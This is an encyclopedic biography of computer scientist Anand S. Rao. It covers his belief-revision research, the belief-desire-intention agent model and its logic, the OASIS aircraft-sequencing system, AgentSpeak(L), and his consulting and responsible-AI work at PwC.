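# Anand S. Rao's career: agent research, PwC and Carnegie Mellon

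## Education, first research and an outline of the career

Anand S. Rao is a computer scientist and former management consultant who teaches at Heinz College, the school of information systems and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His best-known research is on agents, programs that sense a changing environment and choose actions to reach their goals. In the 1990s, at a laboratory in Melbourne, he helped create the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a design in which an agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. He then left research for business and rose to lead the worldwide artificial intelligence work of PwC, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms.

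Rao spent about twelve years using logic to study how a program should form beliefs and act on them, then roughly twice as long advising companies, first on strategy and later on how to use AI.

### The career in dates

Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anand Rao*, a biography from his PwC years, gives the most complete set of dates. Carnegie Mellon University's *Anand Rao* adds the year of his scholarship, his business school distinction and his current post.

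| Years | Place | Degree or position |
|---|---|---|
| To 1984 | Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS), Pilani, India | Master's degree in computer science |
| 1985–1988 | University of Sydney | University Postgraduate Research Award, 1985; PhD in artificial intelligence, 1988 |
| 1988–1997 | Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII), Melbourne | Chief Research Scientist |
| 1997 | Melbourne Business School | MBA in finance and technology, with an Award of Distinction |
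| 1997–1998 | Agent Oriented Software | Role not given |
| 1998–2000 | Mitchell Madison Group | Associate |
| 2000–2001 | marchFIRST | Associate |
| 2001–2010 | Diamond Management & Technology Consultants | Manager, then Principal, then Partner |
| From November 2010 | PwC | Partner, later Global AI Leader |
| By November 2023 | Carnegie Mellon University, Heinz College | Distinguished Service Professor |

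Rao can have spent only about a year at Agent Oriented Software, an Australian company that builds autonomous systems, and Carnegie Mellon's profile omits it, going straight from AAII to consulting. Before he became a consultant, he also taught and supervised doctoral students at the University of Melbourne and was programme director of its Centre for Intelligent Decision Systems, according to PwC's *Anand Rao*. M&Community's *Anand Rao* also lists a student fellowship at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center, without a year.

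Rao told Sharma in *Unlocking the Future*, an interview on the data-science site Analytics Vidhya, that he took the MBA and went into consulting because interest in AI had declined. He had entered the field during an upswing, when Japan's "fifth-generation" programme to build computers for AI was in fashion, and had combined theory with projects for NASA and for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Deep learning later gave him a reason to combine AI and business.

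Rao moved from PwC to Carnegie Mellon between September 2022 and November 2023. Business Chief Europe (2022) listed him as PwC's Global AI Lead in its September issue. Mishra, Koopman and colleagues' *AI specialization for pathways of economic diversification* (2023), published in *Scientific Reports* on 9 November 2023, lists him as an author affiliated with Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College. Later that month, the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership introduced him to a webinar audience as a Carnegie Mellon professor (*Getting Beyond The Hype On AI*, 2023). He probably moved before the very end of this period, since authors usually settle their affiliations before a paper appears. Some directories, including OECD's *Anand Rao*, still list him at PwC.

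Rao therefore spent twelve or thirteen years at PwC. "Decades" fits only his consulting career as a whole, which began at Mitchell Madison in 1998 and lasted about 25 years. Insurance Thought Leadership credited him with more than twenty years "as a partner at PwC and a predecessor company". The total is right if it includes his time at Diamond, but he joined Diamond as a manager and became a partner later. Business Chief Europe's "more than 35 years of industry and consulting experience" is also generous, because Rao was still a doctoral student thirty-five years before September 2022.

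The accounts of his student days are harder to reconcile. In the interview with Sharma, Rao said his interest in research began with early projects such as displaying Indian languages on a screen, "quite a challenge back in 1986-87", and that this work led him to Australia and the Sydney scholarship. According to his biographies, he finished at BITS in 1984 and won the scholarship in 1985. RegHorizon's *Dr. Anand Rao* and the Carnegie Mellon page both give 1985, but they share whole sentences, so they count as one source. The doctorate is better evidence for the earlier date, because if Rao had still been in India in 1987, he would have had about a year to earn his PhD at Sydney. Most likely Rao or the interview's write-up dated the language project a few years too late.

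The degrees are the same in each source, but their labels differ. ExpertFile's *Anand Rao*, a profile that Carnegie Mellon manages, gives the same three years, 1984, 1988 and 1997. The World Economic Forum's *Anand S. Rao* lists the first degree as an MSc (Tech), the doctorate as one in computer science and the MBA as an honours degree. None of these pages lists a bachelor's degree, and Rao told Sharma that BITS was one of only two undergraduate schools in India then teaching computer science, so the master's may have been his first degree.

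Rao's publications are easy to confuse with those of another Anand Rao listed on ExpertFile, a professor of communication at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia. The second Rao writes about generative AI in education and co-edited a 2023 book on ChatGPT.

### Belief revision

Rao's biographies give neither the title of his thesis nor the name of a supervisor. The best guide to his research at the end of his doctorate is a pair of 1989 papers he wrote with Norman Y. Foo. *Minimal Change and Maximal Coherence* takes up six pages in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They took *Formal Theories of Belief Revision*, which is twice as long, to the first international conference on knowledge representation and reasoning.

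Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. A program that acts on its own needs a way to do this because its information is incomplete and sometimes wrong. *Dynamics of Beliefs*, a short survey of the field, describes this ability as one of the major components of any autonomous agent.

Belief revision was about four years old as a subject when Rao and Foo published. Its core is still the theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985, known by their initials as the AGM model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows logically from it. No real reasoner believes everything that follows from their beliefs, but the mathematics gets much harder without this assumption.

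Three operations change the set. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p together with its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, takes p out, along with whatever else must go so that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent. A formula named after the philosopher Isaac Levi builds revision out of the other two:

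K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". To accept a sentence, the agent first stops believing its opposite and then adds the sentence.

Suppose an agent believes that a switch is on (p) and that if the switch is on, the lamp is lit (if p then q). It therefore believes that the lamp is lit (q). Then it sees that the lamp is dark. By Levi's formula, it must give up q before it can accept ¬q. But q follows from the other two beliefs, so removing q alone doesn't work. The agent has to give up p, the rule, or both, and logic does not determine which.

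A possible world is one complete way things could be. (In Rao's later BDI logic, the term means a branching tree of possible futures.) Two yes-or-no facts, whether the switch is on and whether the lamp is lit, make four worlds. The agent's initial beliefs allow only the world where the switch is on and the lamp is lit. When the agent sees that the lamp is dark, it rules out that world and has two others to choose from. If it chooses the one where the switch is on, it keeps p and gives up the rule. If it chooses the one where the switch is off, it keeps the rule and concludes that it was wrong about the switch. An agent that doesn't choose believes only that the lamp is dark, so a single observation has made it give up both its belief about the switch and its rule about lamps.

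"Change as little as possible" sounds like the way to decide, but it needs a yardstick. Count the facts that differ from the original world, and the first option wins: only the lamp has changed. The price is a general rule. Gärdenfors proposed a different measure, which he called entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched the more useful it is in inquiry, and the agent should give up the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so in general the law should stay and the fact should go. By that measure the agent keeps its rule and decides that the switch is off. (Anyone who has changed a light bulb might rank this particular rule lower.)

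The AGM model also includes a postulate called Recovery, which limits losses by requiring that an agent who removes a belief and then puts it back regains everything lost in the removal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most debated postulate in the field and gives a counterexample about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells the reader that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery would also restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, even though they came from the novel.

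### Minimal change, coherence and actions

Rao and Foo began from a gap between two active areas of AI research, belief revision and reasoning about actions. Reasoning about actions means predicting what a situation will be like after someone acts. Both areas dealt with change, but there had been very little work on principles common to them.

They based their formal account of belief revision on two principles, minimal change and maximal coherence, which they then applied to actions. Minimal change means keeping as many existing beliefs as possible. Coherence, as philosophers of the time used the word, means that the remaining beliefs support and explain one another. The two principles can conflict. In the lamp example, changing the fewest facts leaves the agent believing that the switch is on and the lamp is dark, with no explanation of why. An agent that also values coherence has a reason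 to prefer the other world, where its rule still explains what it sees.

The connection to actions comes from two long-standing problems in AI. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Turning on a switch does not open the door, repaint the wall or move the table, and a programmer could not list every such fact. The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects, which are changes caused by other changes.

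Belief revision offers a way to approach both problems by treating the result of an action as new information. Suppose the agent believes that the switch is off, the lamp is dark and the door is shut, and holds the same rule as before. When it turns the switch on, it must give up the belief that the switch is off. It must also give up either the belief that the lamp is dark or the rule. If it ranks the rule higher, it concludes that the lamp is now lit, which is the indirect effect. The switch has no bearing on the door, so the agent continues to believe that the door is shut without needing an axiom to preserve that belief.

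Rao and Foo claimed "an elegant solution to the conceptual frame and ramification problems". The word "conceptual" limits the claim, since defining which beliefs ought to survive does not provide a fast way to compute them. They also said that the theory makes it easier to reason about a world that changes while an action is under way. This went beyond AGM, which has no explicit representation of time.

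They suggested more broadly that the two principles "seem to unify belief revision and reasoning about actions". Later work instead separated two operations. Delgrande, Nayak and Pagnucco (2004) describe what had become the usual division, in which revision corrects or completes beliefs about a static world and update handles news that the world has changed. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* credits Keller and Winslett with noticing that the two processes are altogether different, and notes that Katsuno and Mendelzon later proposed separate postulates for update.

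For example, suppose an agent knows that either the door or the window is open, but not both. If it learns that the door is open, it should conclude that the window is shut. This is revision, in which the agent keeps all its old beliefs and adds the new one because they are consistent. Now suppose a robot makes sure the door is open. The agent again learns that the door is open, but it should conclude nothing about the window, because if the window was open before, it still is. An agent that applied AGM revision to the robot's action would wrongly believe that the window is shut.

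This counts against using one operation for both jobs. It counts less against the idea that both jobs obey a common principle, because update also keeps change small, though separately for each world the agent thinks possible. An agent that both acts and observes also cannot keep the two jobs separate for long. If the agent in the example looks at the window after the robot has been to the door and finds the window open, it can work out that the door was shut at the start. An observation made after the action has then changed its beliefs about the time before. Twenty-five years after Rao and Foo asked what the two kinds of reasoning share, Hunter and Delgrande (2014) studied such sequences in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, including cases where the agent starts with false beliefs and where some actions call for revision and others for update. They found that revision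 and update interact in complex ways, and built a new class of operators to handle them together.

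## The belief-desire-intention model and the Australian institute

Rao had worked with Foo on what a program should believe after something changes. At the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII) in Melbourne, he turned to how a program should decide what to do next. AAII was a research and software laboratory that opened in 1988 as a federal government initiative, with support from the state of Victoria, the Computer Power Group and SRI International, a Californian research institute. It had more than 40 staff at its peak and closed in 1999.

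The institute's director, Michael Georgeff, came from SRI. He and Amy Lansky had already built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a program that picks from a library of ready-made plans as its circumstances change, so he and Rao were partly writing a theory for software that already ran. They took the main idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is a partial plan that a person has committed to carrying out, separate from their beliefs and desires. Most philosophers had treated intention as some combination of the two.

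In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel paper by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, explains his view of what intentions are for. Bratman asked why people form plans at all, and concluded that plans limit what they have to think about. For example, someone who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train doesn't weigh up every other way of spending the morning.

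### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

In *BDI Agents*, a 1995 conference paper, Rao and Georgeff used air traffic control to argue that a system needs beliefs and desires. It needs beliefs because aircraft report the wind only at some places and times, so it has to store what it has learned. It needs desires because it has several objectives at once, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and keeping the runway busy, and it may not be able to meet them all. These mental terms are labels for parts of a program. A belief, for example, can be a variable or a database entry.

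Rao and Georgeff's solution was for the system to keep its chosen plan in memory, as an intention, and reconsider it only when something important happens. They rejected two alternatives. Under classical decision theory, the system would choose again from scratch if the wind changed, but the wind might change once more while it was choosing. An ordinary computer program would carry on to the end regardless, so it could be following a plan that no longer worked.

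Georgeff's evidence was a 1991 experiment he had published with David Kinny. A simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points that appeared, vanished and changed value. A "cautious" robot replanned at every change and a "bold" one only at crucial moments. Georgeff reported that even a program that never replanned did better than the cautious robot when the grid changed slowly, but soon fell behind when it changed quickly. He concluded that an agent should commit to its plans but be able to reopen them.

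Rao and Georgeff stated that the argument assumes the agent can tell instantly which changes might matter. If working that out took as long as replanning, commitment would save no time.

### The logic

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff had already turned the idea into a logic. A possible world in this logic is a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. If the agent is unsure of the facts, the logic represents each way they might be as a separate tree.

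The 1995 paper includes a procedure for deriving these worlds from a decision tree, which decision theorists use to map choices and chance events. At each chance point, the procedure makes one copy of the tree for each possible outcome and deletes the point. It repeats this until only choices are left.

For example, an aircraft may or may not meet a headwind, and each possibility is a tree whose branches are flying slowly, flying fast and high, and flying fast and low. The two full trees are the agent's belief-accessible worlds, the ones it thinks possible. Removing every branch that misses the landing time leaves the desire-accessible worlds. In the headwind tree, only the two fast branches remain. Keeping only the best of the remaining branches, perhaps the one that burns the least fuel, leaves the intention-accessible worlds. The agent believes something if it is true in all its belief-accessible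 worlds, and it desires or intends something if it is true in all the corresponding worlds.

The 1991 paper has goals in place of desires. Desires can conflict with one another, but goals must be consistent, and the agent must believe that it can achieve them. Rao and Georgeff called this second requirement strong realism. Formally, every belief-accessible world must contain a goal-accessible world as a smaller tree inside it. It follows that

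GOAL(optional p) → BEL(optional p)

where "optional" means true on at least one branch. (Its opposite, "inevitable", means true on every branch.) They also worked out a looser version, weak realism, under which the agent only has to avoid goals that it believes to be impossible. The two come apart when an agent is in doubt. If it can land by 19:00 in one of its belief-accessible worlds but not in the other, strong realism forbids the goal of landing by 19:00 and weak realism allows it.

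Both differ from the "realism" of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose 1990 logic of intention was the main rival. In their system, an agent that believes something also has it as a goal. A patient who wants a filling and believes that fillings always hurt therefore also wants the pain. Rao and Georgeff avoided this by letting the patient have extra goal-accessible worlds that match none of her beliefs. If the filling is painless in one of those worlds, pain is not true in all her goal-accessible worlds, so it isn't a goal. She can still use her belief about the pain to decide to bring a painkiller. The solution is slightly odd because it relies on a world she considers impossible, but it works however firmly she holds the belief.

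The logic shares the AGM model's unrealistic assumption about belief, and its agents even intend every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged the problem but kept the standard treatment. They also declined to name one correct set of rules. By 1995 they had described twelve combinations of constraints, and a designer could choose one to suit the application.

### Three ways of keeping a commitment

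A commitment strategy is the rule that says when an agent keeps an intention and when it drops it. The 1991 paper defines three. Written in full, the rule for blind commitment is

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))

Here ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". An agent that intends to bring about p keeps that intention until it believes p is true. The other two strategies change only what comes after the "until".

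| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | It believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(p) or not BEL(optional ◇p) | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(p) or not GOAL(optional ◇p) | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Under strong realism, an agent that stops believing p is possible can't keep p as a goal. An open-minded agent therefore gives up its intention to achieve p whenever a single-minded one would. It also does so if it drops the goal for any other reason.

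Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. This follows from their rule that no agent keeps an intention forever, because a blindly committed agent can drop one only when it believes it has succeeded. Proving that it actually succeeds requires the further assumption that its beliefs are true. They admitted that these theorems were "not as useful as one would like", partly because they hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then proved a more useful theorem for a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and keeps its relevant beliefs.

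### From logic to a working program

A program could not simply run this logic. Proving what follows from a set of beliefs can take an unlimited amount of time, and an aircraft cannot wait. Rao and Georgeff therefore described an interpreter, a loop that keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures and takes in news through a queue of events. Each time round, it goes through seven steps:

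1. Read the event queue and list the options it opens up.
2. Deliberate, which means selecting some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. Carry out an action, if an intention calls for one now.
5. Put any new outside events in the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

Steps 6 and 7 match the two conditions under which a single-minded agent lets go.

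This loop was still an ideal, because its steps relied on proofs that a computer might never finish. Three simplifications made it practical. First, the agent stores only plain facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". The agent in the earlier example could not record its belief that either the door or the window was open. The restriction removes most of the difficulty of revising beliefs, because without rules such as "if the switch is on, the lamp is lit" the agent has no chain of consequences to untangle. Second, people write the plans in advance. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. Third, an intention becomes a stack, the ordinary structure that programs use to keep track of unfinished tasks, with each plan on top of the larger plan it serves.

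A designer could also adjust commitment by adding a procedure at the end of the loop to control which changes in the agent's intentions reached the first step. PRS and its successor at AAII, dMARS, worked in a similar way.

### Landing aircraft at Sydney

AAII's showpiece was OASIS, a system to help the controller who decides the order in which aircraft land at Sydney airport. *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (Australian Aviation, 1991) reported that questions had already been asked about it in the federal parliament. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) gives the fullest account of the design. Rao did not co-write it, but Ljungberg and Lucas thanked him for reviewing drafts.

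Sydney airport could land as many as 60 aircraft an hour in good weather, but some runway combinations cut that to 12. OASIS gave each arriving aircraft its own agent, which predicted when the aircraft would land, checked its progress and proposed changes of speed or route. Five other agents worked on the traffic as a whole. One of them, the sequencer, searched for the landing order with the least delay, and could return the best order found so far if time ran out. Up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once. The controller chose among the system's suggestions and could overrule them.

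Ljungberg and Lucas work through a case with three aircraft, S1, N and S2, which would reach the runway at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03 if left alone. The aircraft have to land three minutes apart. OASIS speeds S1 up from 300 to 320 knots so that it lands at 01:00, then slows N to 280 knots to land at 01:03 and S2 to 260 knots to land at 01:06. The total delay is four minutes, instead of the six it would have been without speeding up S1.

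Suppose a headwind then makes N pass a radio beacon a minute late. N's own agent calculates that returning to 300 knots will still let it land at 01:03, so OASIS keeps the landing order. Under classical decision theory, any change in the wind would be a reason to work out the whole sequence again. Rao and Georgeff described the sequencer as single-minded because it kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could land at its scheduled time.

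If the headwind is so strong that N can't land at 01:03 at any speed, the single-minded sequencer drops the schedule and computes another, which moves S2 as well. By the definitions, a blindly committed sequencer would keep holding the 01:03 slot for N even though N couldn't use it. An open-minded sequencer would respond to this wind as the single-minded one does. The two would differ if the wind changed direction and the controllers wanted to use another runway. If every aircraft could still make its old time, the single-minded sequencer would keep the old schedule, while the open-minded one would drop it because nobody wanted it any more.

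The real system was probably less strict than the label suggests. An undated description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, says OASIS could respond to emergencies and other changes in what its users wanted, and could quickly recalculate the sequence for a change of runway.

OASIS very likely never went beyond trials. In 1995 it was running alongside the controllers at Sydney on live radar data, and according to the undated description the prototype passed its operational tests that April. AAII planned a commercial version called HORIZON, with a first release in late 1997, but there is no known record of an airport using either one. Ljungberg and Lucas had compared OASIS with a competing program, MAESTRO, a conventional French system that was then in use at Orly airport near Paris and could handle only one runway. *A-CDM Implementation in Australia*, a recent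 presentation on airport coordination, lists Maestro, almost certainly a descendant of the French program, among the systems that supply arrival times at Australian airports.

### Air combat

AAII's work for the Australian defence science organisation lasted longer. The institute built simulations of air combat in which agents played the pilots. Rao wrote a 1992 paper with his colleagues David Morley, Mario Selvestrel and Graeme Murray on how such agents choose and carry out team tactics. An older simulation had expressed the pilots' reasoning as rules in the programming language FORTRAN. Rao and Georgeff reported that when AAII replaced those rules with plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day.

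That is the most concrete benefit they claimed for the approach, although the claim rests on the developers' own account of a single project. They credited the plan language, which let users write down tactics without low-level programming, and the ability to add a new plan to the library without changing the others. Neither advantage depends on the logic of possible worlds, so a good library of plans in another language might have saved as much time.

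The work went on after the institute ended. In *AOS drives AI innovation*, Levick (2023) traces Agent Oriented Software, Rao's next employer, back to AAII. The company released its own BDI software, JACK, in 1997 and continued the air-combat modelling for the same defence organisation.

### AgentSpeak(L)

In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, describe as an attempt to distil the essential features of PRS. A program consists of some starting beliefs and a library of plans. A plan for a late aircraft might look like this:

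`+late(Plane) : can_speed_up(Plane) <- increase_speed(Plane); !check_progress(Plane).`

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign means that the agent has just acquired a belief, in this case that some plane is late. The context comes next and has to match the agent's current beliefs, so the agent considers this plan only if it believes the plane can go faster. The body comes after the arrow. Here it consists of an action and then a new goal, marked with an exclamation mark, for which the agent will look for another plan. A second plan could have the same trigger but apply when the plane is already at full speed, and in its body the agent would ask for a later landing time. The agent picks between the two plans as it runs.

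Rao's language lacked communication between agents and a way to update beliefs, both of which working systems need. Vieira and colleagues later supplied exact rules for communication. The lack of belief updating was surprising because Rao had started out in belief revision. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) notes that Jason, a well-known Java-based interpreter for the language, fills this gap by letting agents update their beliefs from what they perceive. People can still use Jason to write and run programs in an extended form of Rao's language.

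### Objections

Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needed all three attitudes, while sociologists and some AI researchers doubted that three were enough. Rao and Georgeff answered the first group with the argument about the changing wind. It is a good argument for storing the current plan, but it doesn't show that the plan has to work as Bratman thought human intentions do. Pollack herself drew this distinction, saying that one can reject Bratman's claim and still find it useful to design programs around beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff conceded the second group's point, arguing for "the necessity (though not the adequacy)" of the three attitudes.

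System builders raised the more practical complaint that nobody could compute with these logics efficiently. Rao and Georgeff responded by using the logic to specify agents and check their behaviour in advance, while running a simpler program. The 1995 paper does not prove that this program conforms to the logic. Later researchers narrowed the gap by starting from the program and defining exactly what it means for an AgentSpeak program to believe, desire or intend something.

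The hardest objection to answer was that BDI agents do not learn. Nothing in the interpreter loop improves the plans, so an agent will keep trying a plan that has failed repeatedly. On the panel, Pollack replied that she saw no evidence that Bratman's idea made an agent unsuited to learning, and that the idea only had to be compatible with a theory of learning, not supply one. Her fellow panellist Milind Tambe pointed out that Soar, a rival architecture with much the same parts under other names, already had a learning mechanism and BDI systems apparently did not. Pollack's defence is sound as far as it goes, but it left others to work out how BDI agents could learn, and that work is unfinished. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys current attempts, and its subtitle includes the words "open challenges".

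### The 2007 award and language-model agents

IFAAMAS, the international foundation for research on autonomous agents, lists the 1991 paper as one of three winners of its Influential Paper Award in 2007. The other two were by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth, and by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus. According to Rao's biographies, the award was for the most influential paper "for the Decade", but the three winning papers date from 1985, 1991 and 1996, a span of more than ten years. The foundation honoured Cohen and Levesque's rival logic in 2006 and a paper by Bratman, David Israel and Pollack in 2008.

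The question of when to reconsider has returned with agents that use a large language model to plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) examines how much of a plan such an agent should carry out before planning again. A longer commitment requires fewer model calls but risks failed actions if an assumption turns out to be wrong. The choice is similar to the one between the bold and the cautious robot, except that thinking here requires model calls. The paper recommends long commitments when the stakes are low and the setting is familiar, and short ones when the stakes are high and the setting is unfamiliar. It also tests mixed strategies that let the user adjust the balance between safety and efficiency.

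Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, looked for the mechanisms of ten older designs, including BDI, in about fifty modern systems. Some of these systems already combine BDI with language models, but they found none that brought together an intention that persists, a rule for reconsidering it, and the ability to change method while the work is under way. They propose experiments to test whether this combination would make agents perform better, and don't claim that it would.

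## Consulting at Diamond and PwC, and the turn to responsible AI

An "AI winter" had sent Rao into business, and in a 2019 podcast interview, PwC Luxembourg's *TechTalk ep16*, he explained how such downturns come about. Researchers promise more than they can deliver, funders pull out, and AI becomes "a dirty word" that people leave off their CVs. Only those with secure university posts carry on, he said.

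Much of his consulting was for insurers. As a partner at Diamond, he wrote for the trade publication Digital Insurance about finding good data scientists and about insurers entering markets where they had almost no data on the risks. Kornik (2010) reported in *A Diamond in the Rough* that PwC completed its purchase of Diamond on 2 November 2010 for about $378 million. More than 500 consultants moved with the firm, which is why Rao's time at PwC begins that month. He later co-led PwC's "Project Blue" research on the future of insurance, according to the Lifeboat Foundation.

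### Simulating policyholders

An early PwC biography names three techniques that Rao used on clients' problems. System dynamics tracks totals and the flows that change them, such as the number of cars in a city as people buy and scrap them. Agent-based simulation simulates the individuals in a market or other system to see how the whole behaves. Behavioural economics studies how people make decisions in practice, and its findings can supply the rules that the simulated individuals follow. According to the World Economic Forum, Rao led modelling of self-driving cars, alternative fuels and car sharing, but his best-documented project is about retirement savings.

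In *Behavioral Simulations*, Lombardi, Paich and Rao (2012) modelled people who own variable annuities, which put the customer's money into investment funds. The version they studied also guarantees withdrawals for life, and the insurer keeps paying even if the account is empty. An insurer therefore needs to know when customers will take money out. Older models treated customers as a single group and assumed that they acted rationally, but real customers often withdraw because they have lost a job or fallen ill.

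The simulation starts with the economy, which can be good (growth above 5%), normal or in recession. The program randomly draws how long each state lasts and which one follows, using probabilities taken from quarterly growth figures for 1954 to 2012. A normal state lasts three quarters on average and is followed by a good economy 63% of the time and a recession 37%.

Each simulated policyholder has an age, a job, an income, spending habits, savings and an attitude to risk. A 50-year-old with a moderate attitude to risk keeps about 60% of his portfolio in shares when the economy is good and 45% in a recession. Someone whose income covers his costs adds to his savings. If his wife falls ill, he works out how much he needs and may look for a job. If he is still short, he draws on his accounts one at a time in a fixed order until he has enough. In one run, a single man who began to retire at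 60 went back to part-time work twice before retiring fully.

Lombardi and colleagues then imagined an insurer that wanted its customers to start withdrawing later. An industry survey of 942 retirees had found that annuity owners tended to draw on their annuities first, although spending ordinary savings first usually saves tax. The researchers ran the simulation with each order.

| Place of the annuity in the order | Partial withdrawals | Value of policies at the end |
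|---|---|---|
| First | 55,224 | About $350 million |
| Fourth, after savings, mutual funds and certificates of deposit | 14,898 | About $760 million |

Withdrawals fell by 73% and the value of the policies more than doubled. But Lombardi and colleagues had changed the order themselves, so the result shows what persuading every customer would be worth to the insurer, not whether advisers could persuade anyone. The researchers also argued that waiting would suit both sides, since customers would pay tax later and receive larger withdrawals, while the insurer would collect fees for longer and expect to spend less on the guarantee. Some of that last saving is money customers would otherwise have received after their accounts ran out, so it is harder to present as a shared benefit.

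Lombardi and colleagues wrote the paper in response to a call from the Society of Actuaries. The insurer in it is hypothetical, so the paper documents the method rather than a client's results. PwC used behavioural simulation again in *Leveraging Behavioral Simulation to Enhance the Four Percent Rule* (2015), which is about a rule of thumb for spending in retirement.

The simulated customers resemble the simulated pilots from Rao's years in Melbourne, and his experience there probably helped. But the customers have attributes and rules of behaviour, with no separate record of what they intend, so they are not BDI agents.

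### Global AI Leader and the $15.7 trillion estimate

Rao was PwC's Global AI Leader by June 2017, when PwC's *Sizing the prize* and the World Economic Forum (2017) both identified him by that title. There is no known announcement of the appointment. He managed a team that built AI systems for clients in finance, healthcare and technology, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. He was also responsible for PwC's research and commercial relationships with universities and start-ups, according to his speaker biography for the conference talk *Executive Briefing* (Rao, 2019).

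His honours from this period came from the business world. His article "A Strategist's Guide to Artificial Intelligence" won a 2017 Azbee Award, a prize for business publications. Corinium, a company that runs data conferences, named him among the top 50 data and analytics professionals in the United States and Canada. He also appeared on lists of the top 50 people in insurance technology and the top 25 technology leaders in consulting.

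*Sizing the prize* made PwC's best-known claim about AI, estimating that it could make the world's output up to 14% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a gain of $15.7 trillion at 2016 prices. Higher productivity would account for $6.6 trillion of this, and the other $9.1 trillion would come from consumers buying more as products became better and more personalized.

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) sets out the method. PwC's AI specialists and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, first rated nearly 300 uses of AI by how far they would improve products, personalise them or save customers time. PwC's economists separately estimated how much work machines could automate and how that would affect productivity. They then fed both results into a model of the world economy in which households, companies and governments respond to one another. In the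 model, world output in 2030 would be about $114 trillion without the new AI.

Rao co-wrote the 2017 report with Gerard Verweij and Euan Cameron, and the technical report with four others, according to the references in his later paper on national strategies. PwC's econometrics unit did the economic modelling, so Rao probably contributed more to the analysis of what AI could do.

PwC warned that the figure was a possible gain and not a forecast of growth. Its baseline already assumed that technology would keep improving at the historical rate, and some of AI's contribution might only maintain that rate. When the economists assumed that the world would take ten years longer to adopt AI, the gain in 2030 fell to $11.2 trillion. In its 2017 report, PwC had asked what would happen if better products failed to materialise, but its 2018 test only reduced their benefit to consumers by 35%, which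 left a gain of $15.2 trillion. But in July 2019 PwC's press release *Leaders Need to Take Responsibility for, and Action on, Responsible AI Practices* (2019) dropped "up to" and said that global GDP "will be 14% higher".

Two prominent later estimates were lower. Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by about 7% over ten years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the ten-year gain for the United States at around 1%. The three figures cover different technologies, places and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but their spread shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

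### National strategies and the move to responsible AI

Responsible AI refers to the governance, testing and design practices intended to make an organisation's AI fair, explainable, secure and accountable. Rao told PwC Luxembourg that ethics had not been prominent when he started out, because AI had few commercial uses and only philosophers discussed problems such as whom a runaway trolley should hit. He thought this had changed in the previous three or four years because of self-driving cars, evidence of bias, and models so complex that people struggled to interpret them.

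He was also advising governments at the time. In the second half of the PwC Luxembourg interview, he said PwC had helped at least 20 countries think through national AI strategies, which cover areas such as investment, research, schooling, retraining and the protection of citizens' data. He expected AI to change jobs more than it destroyed them. If AI took over 20 of a worker's 100 tasks, he argued, an employer could not just dismiss one worker in five, because people would fill the time with other useful work. Filling the time would be much harder if AI took over 80 tasks. He opposed a tax on robots, preferring to let the wealth grow and then share it out, but he thought most of it would go to the richest 1% if governments did nothing.

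His January 2019 article in strategy+business, *Is AI the next frontier for national competitive advantage?*, described the choices facing governments. For example, a system that is easy to explain may also be easier to attack. He expanded the article into PwC's *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sorts the risks of AI into six kinds. Social, ethical and economic risks, such as unemployment and monopoly, need action by governments or society as a whole. Performance, control and security risks, such as biased results, machines that people cannot stop, and hacking, arise inside companies.

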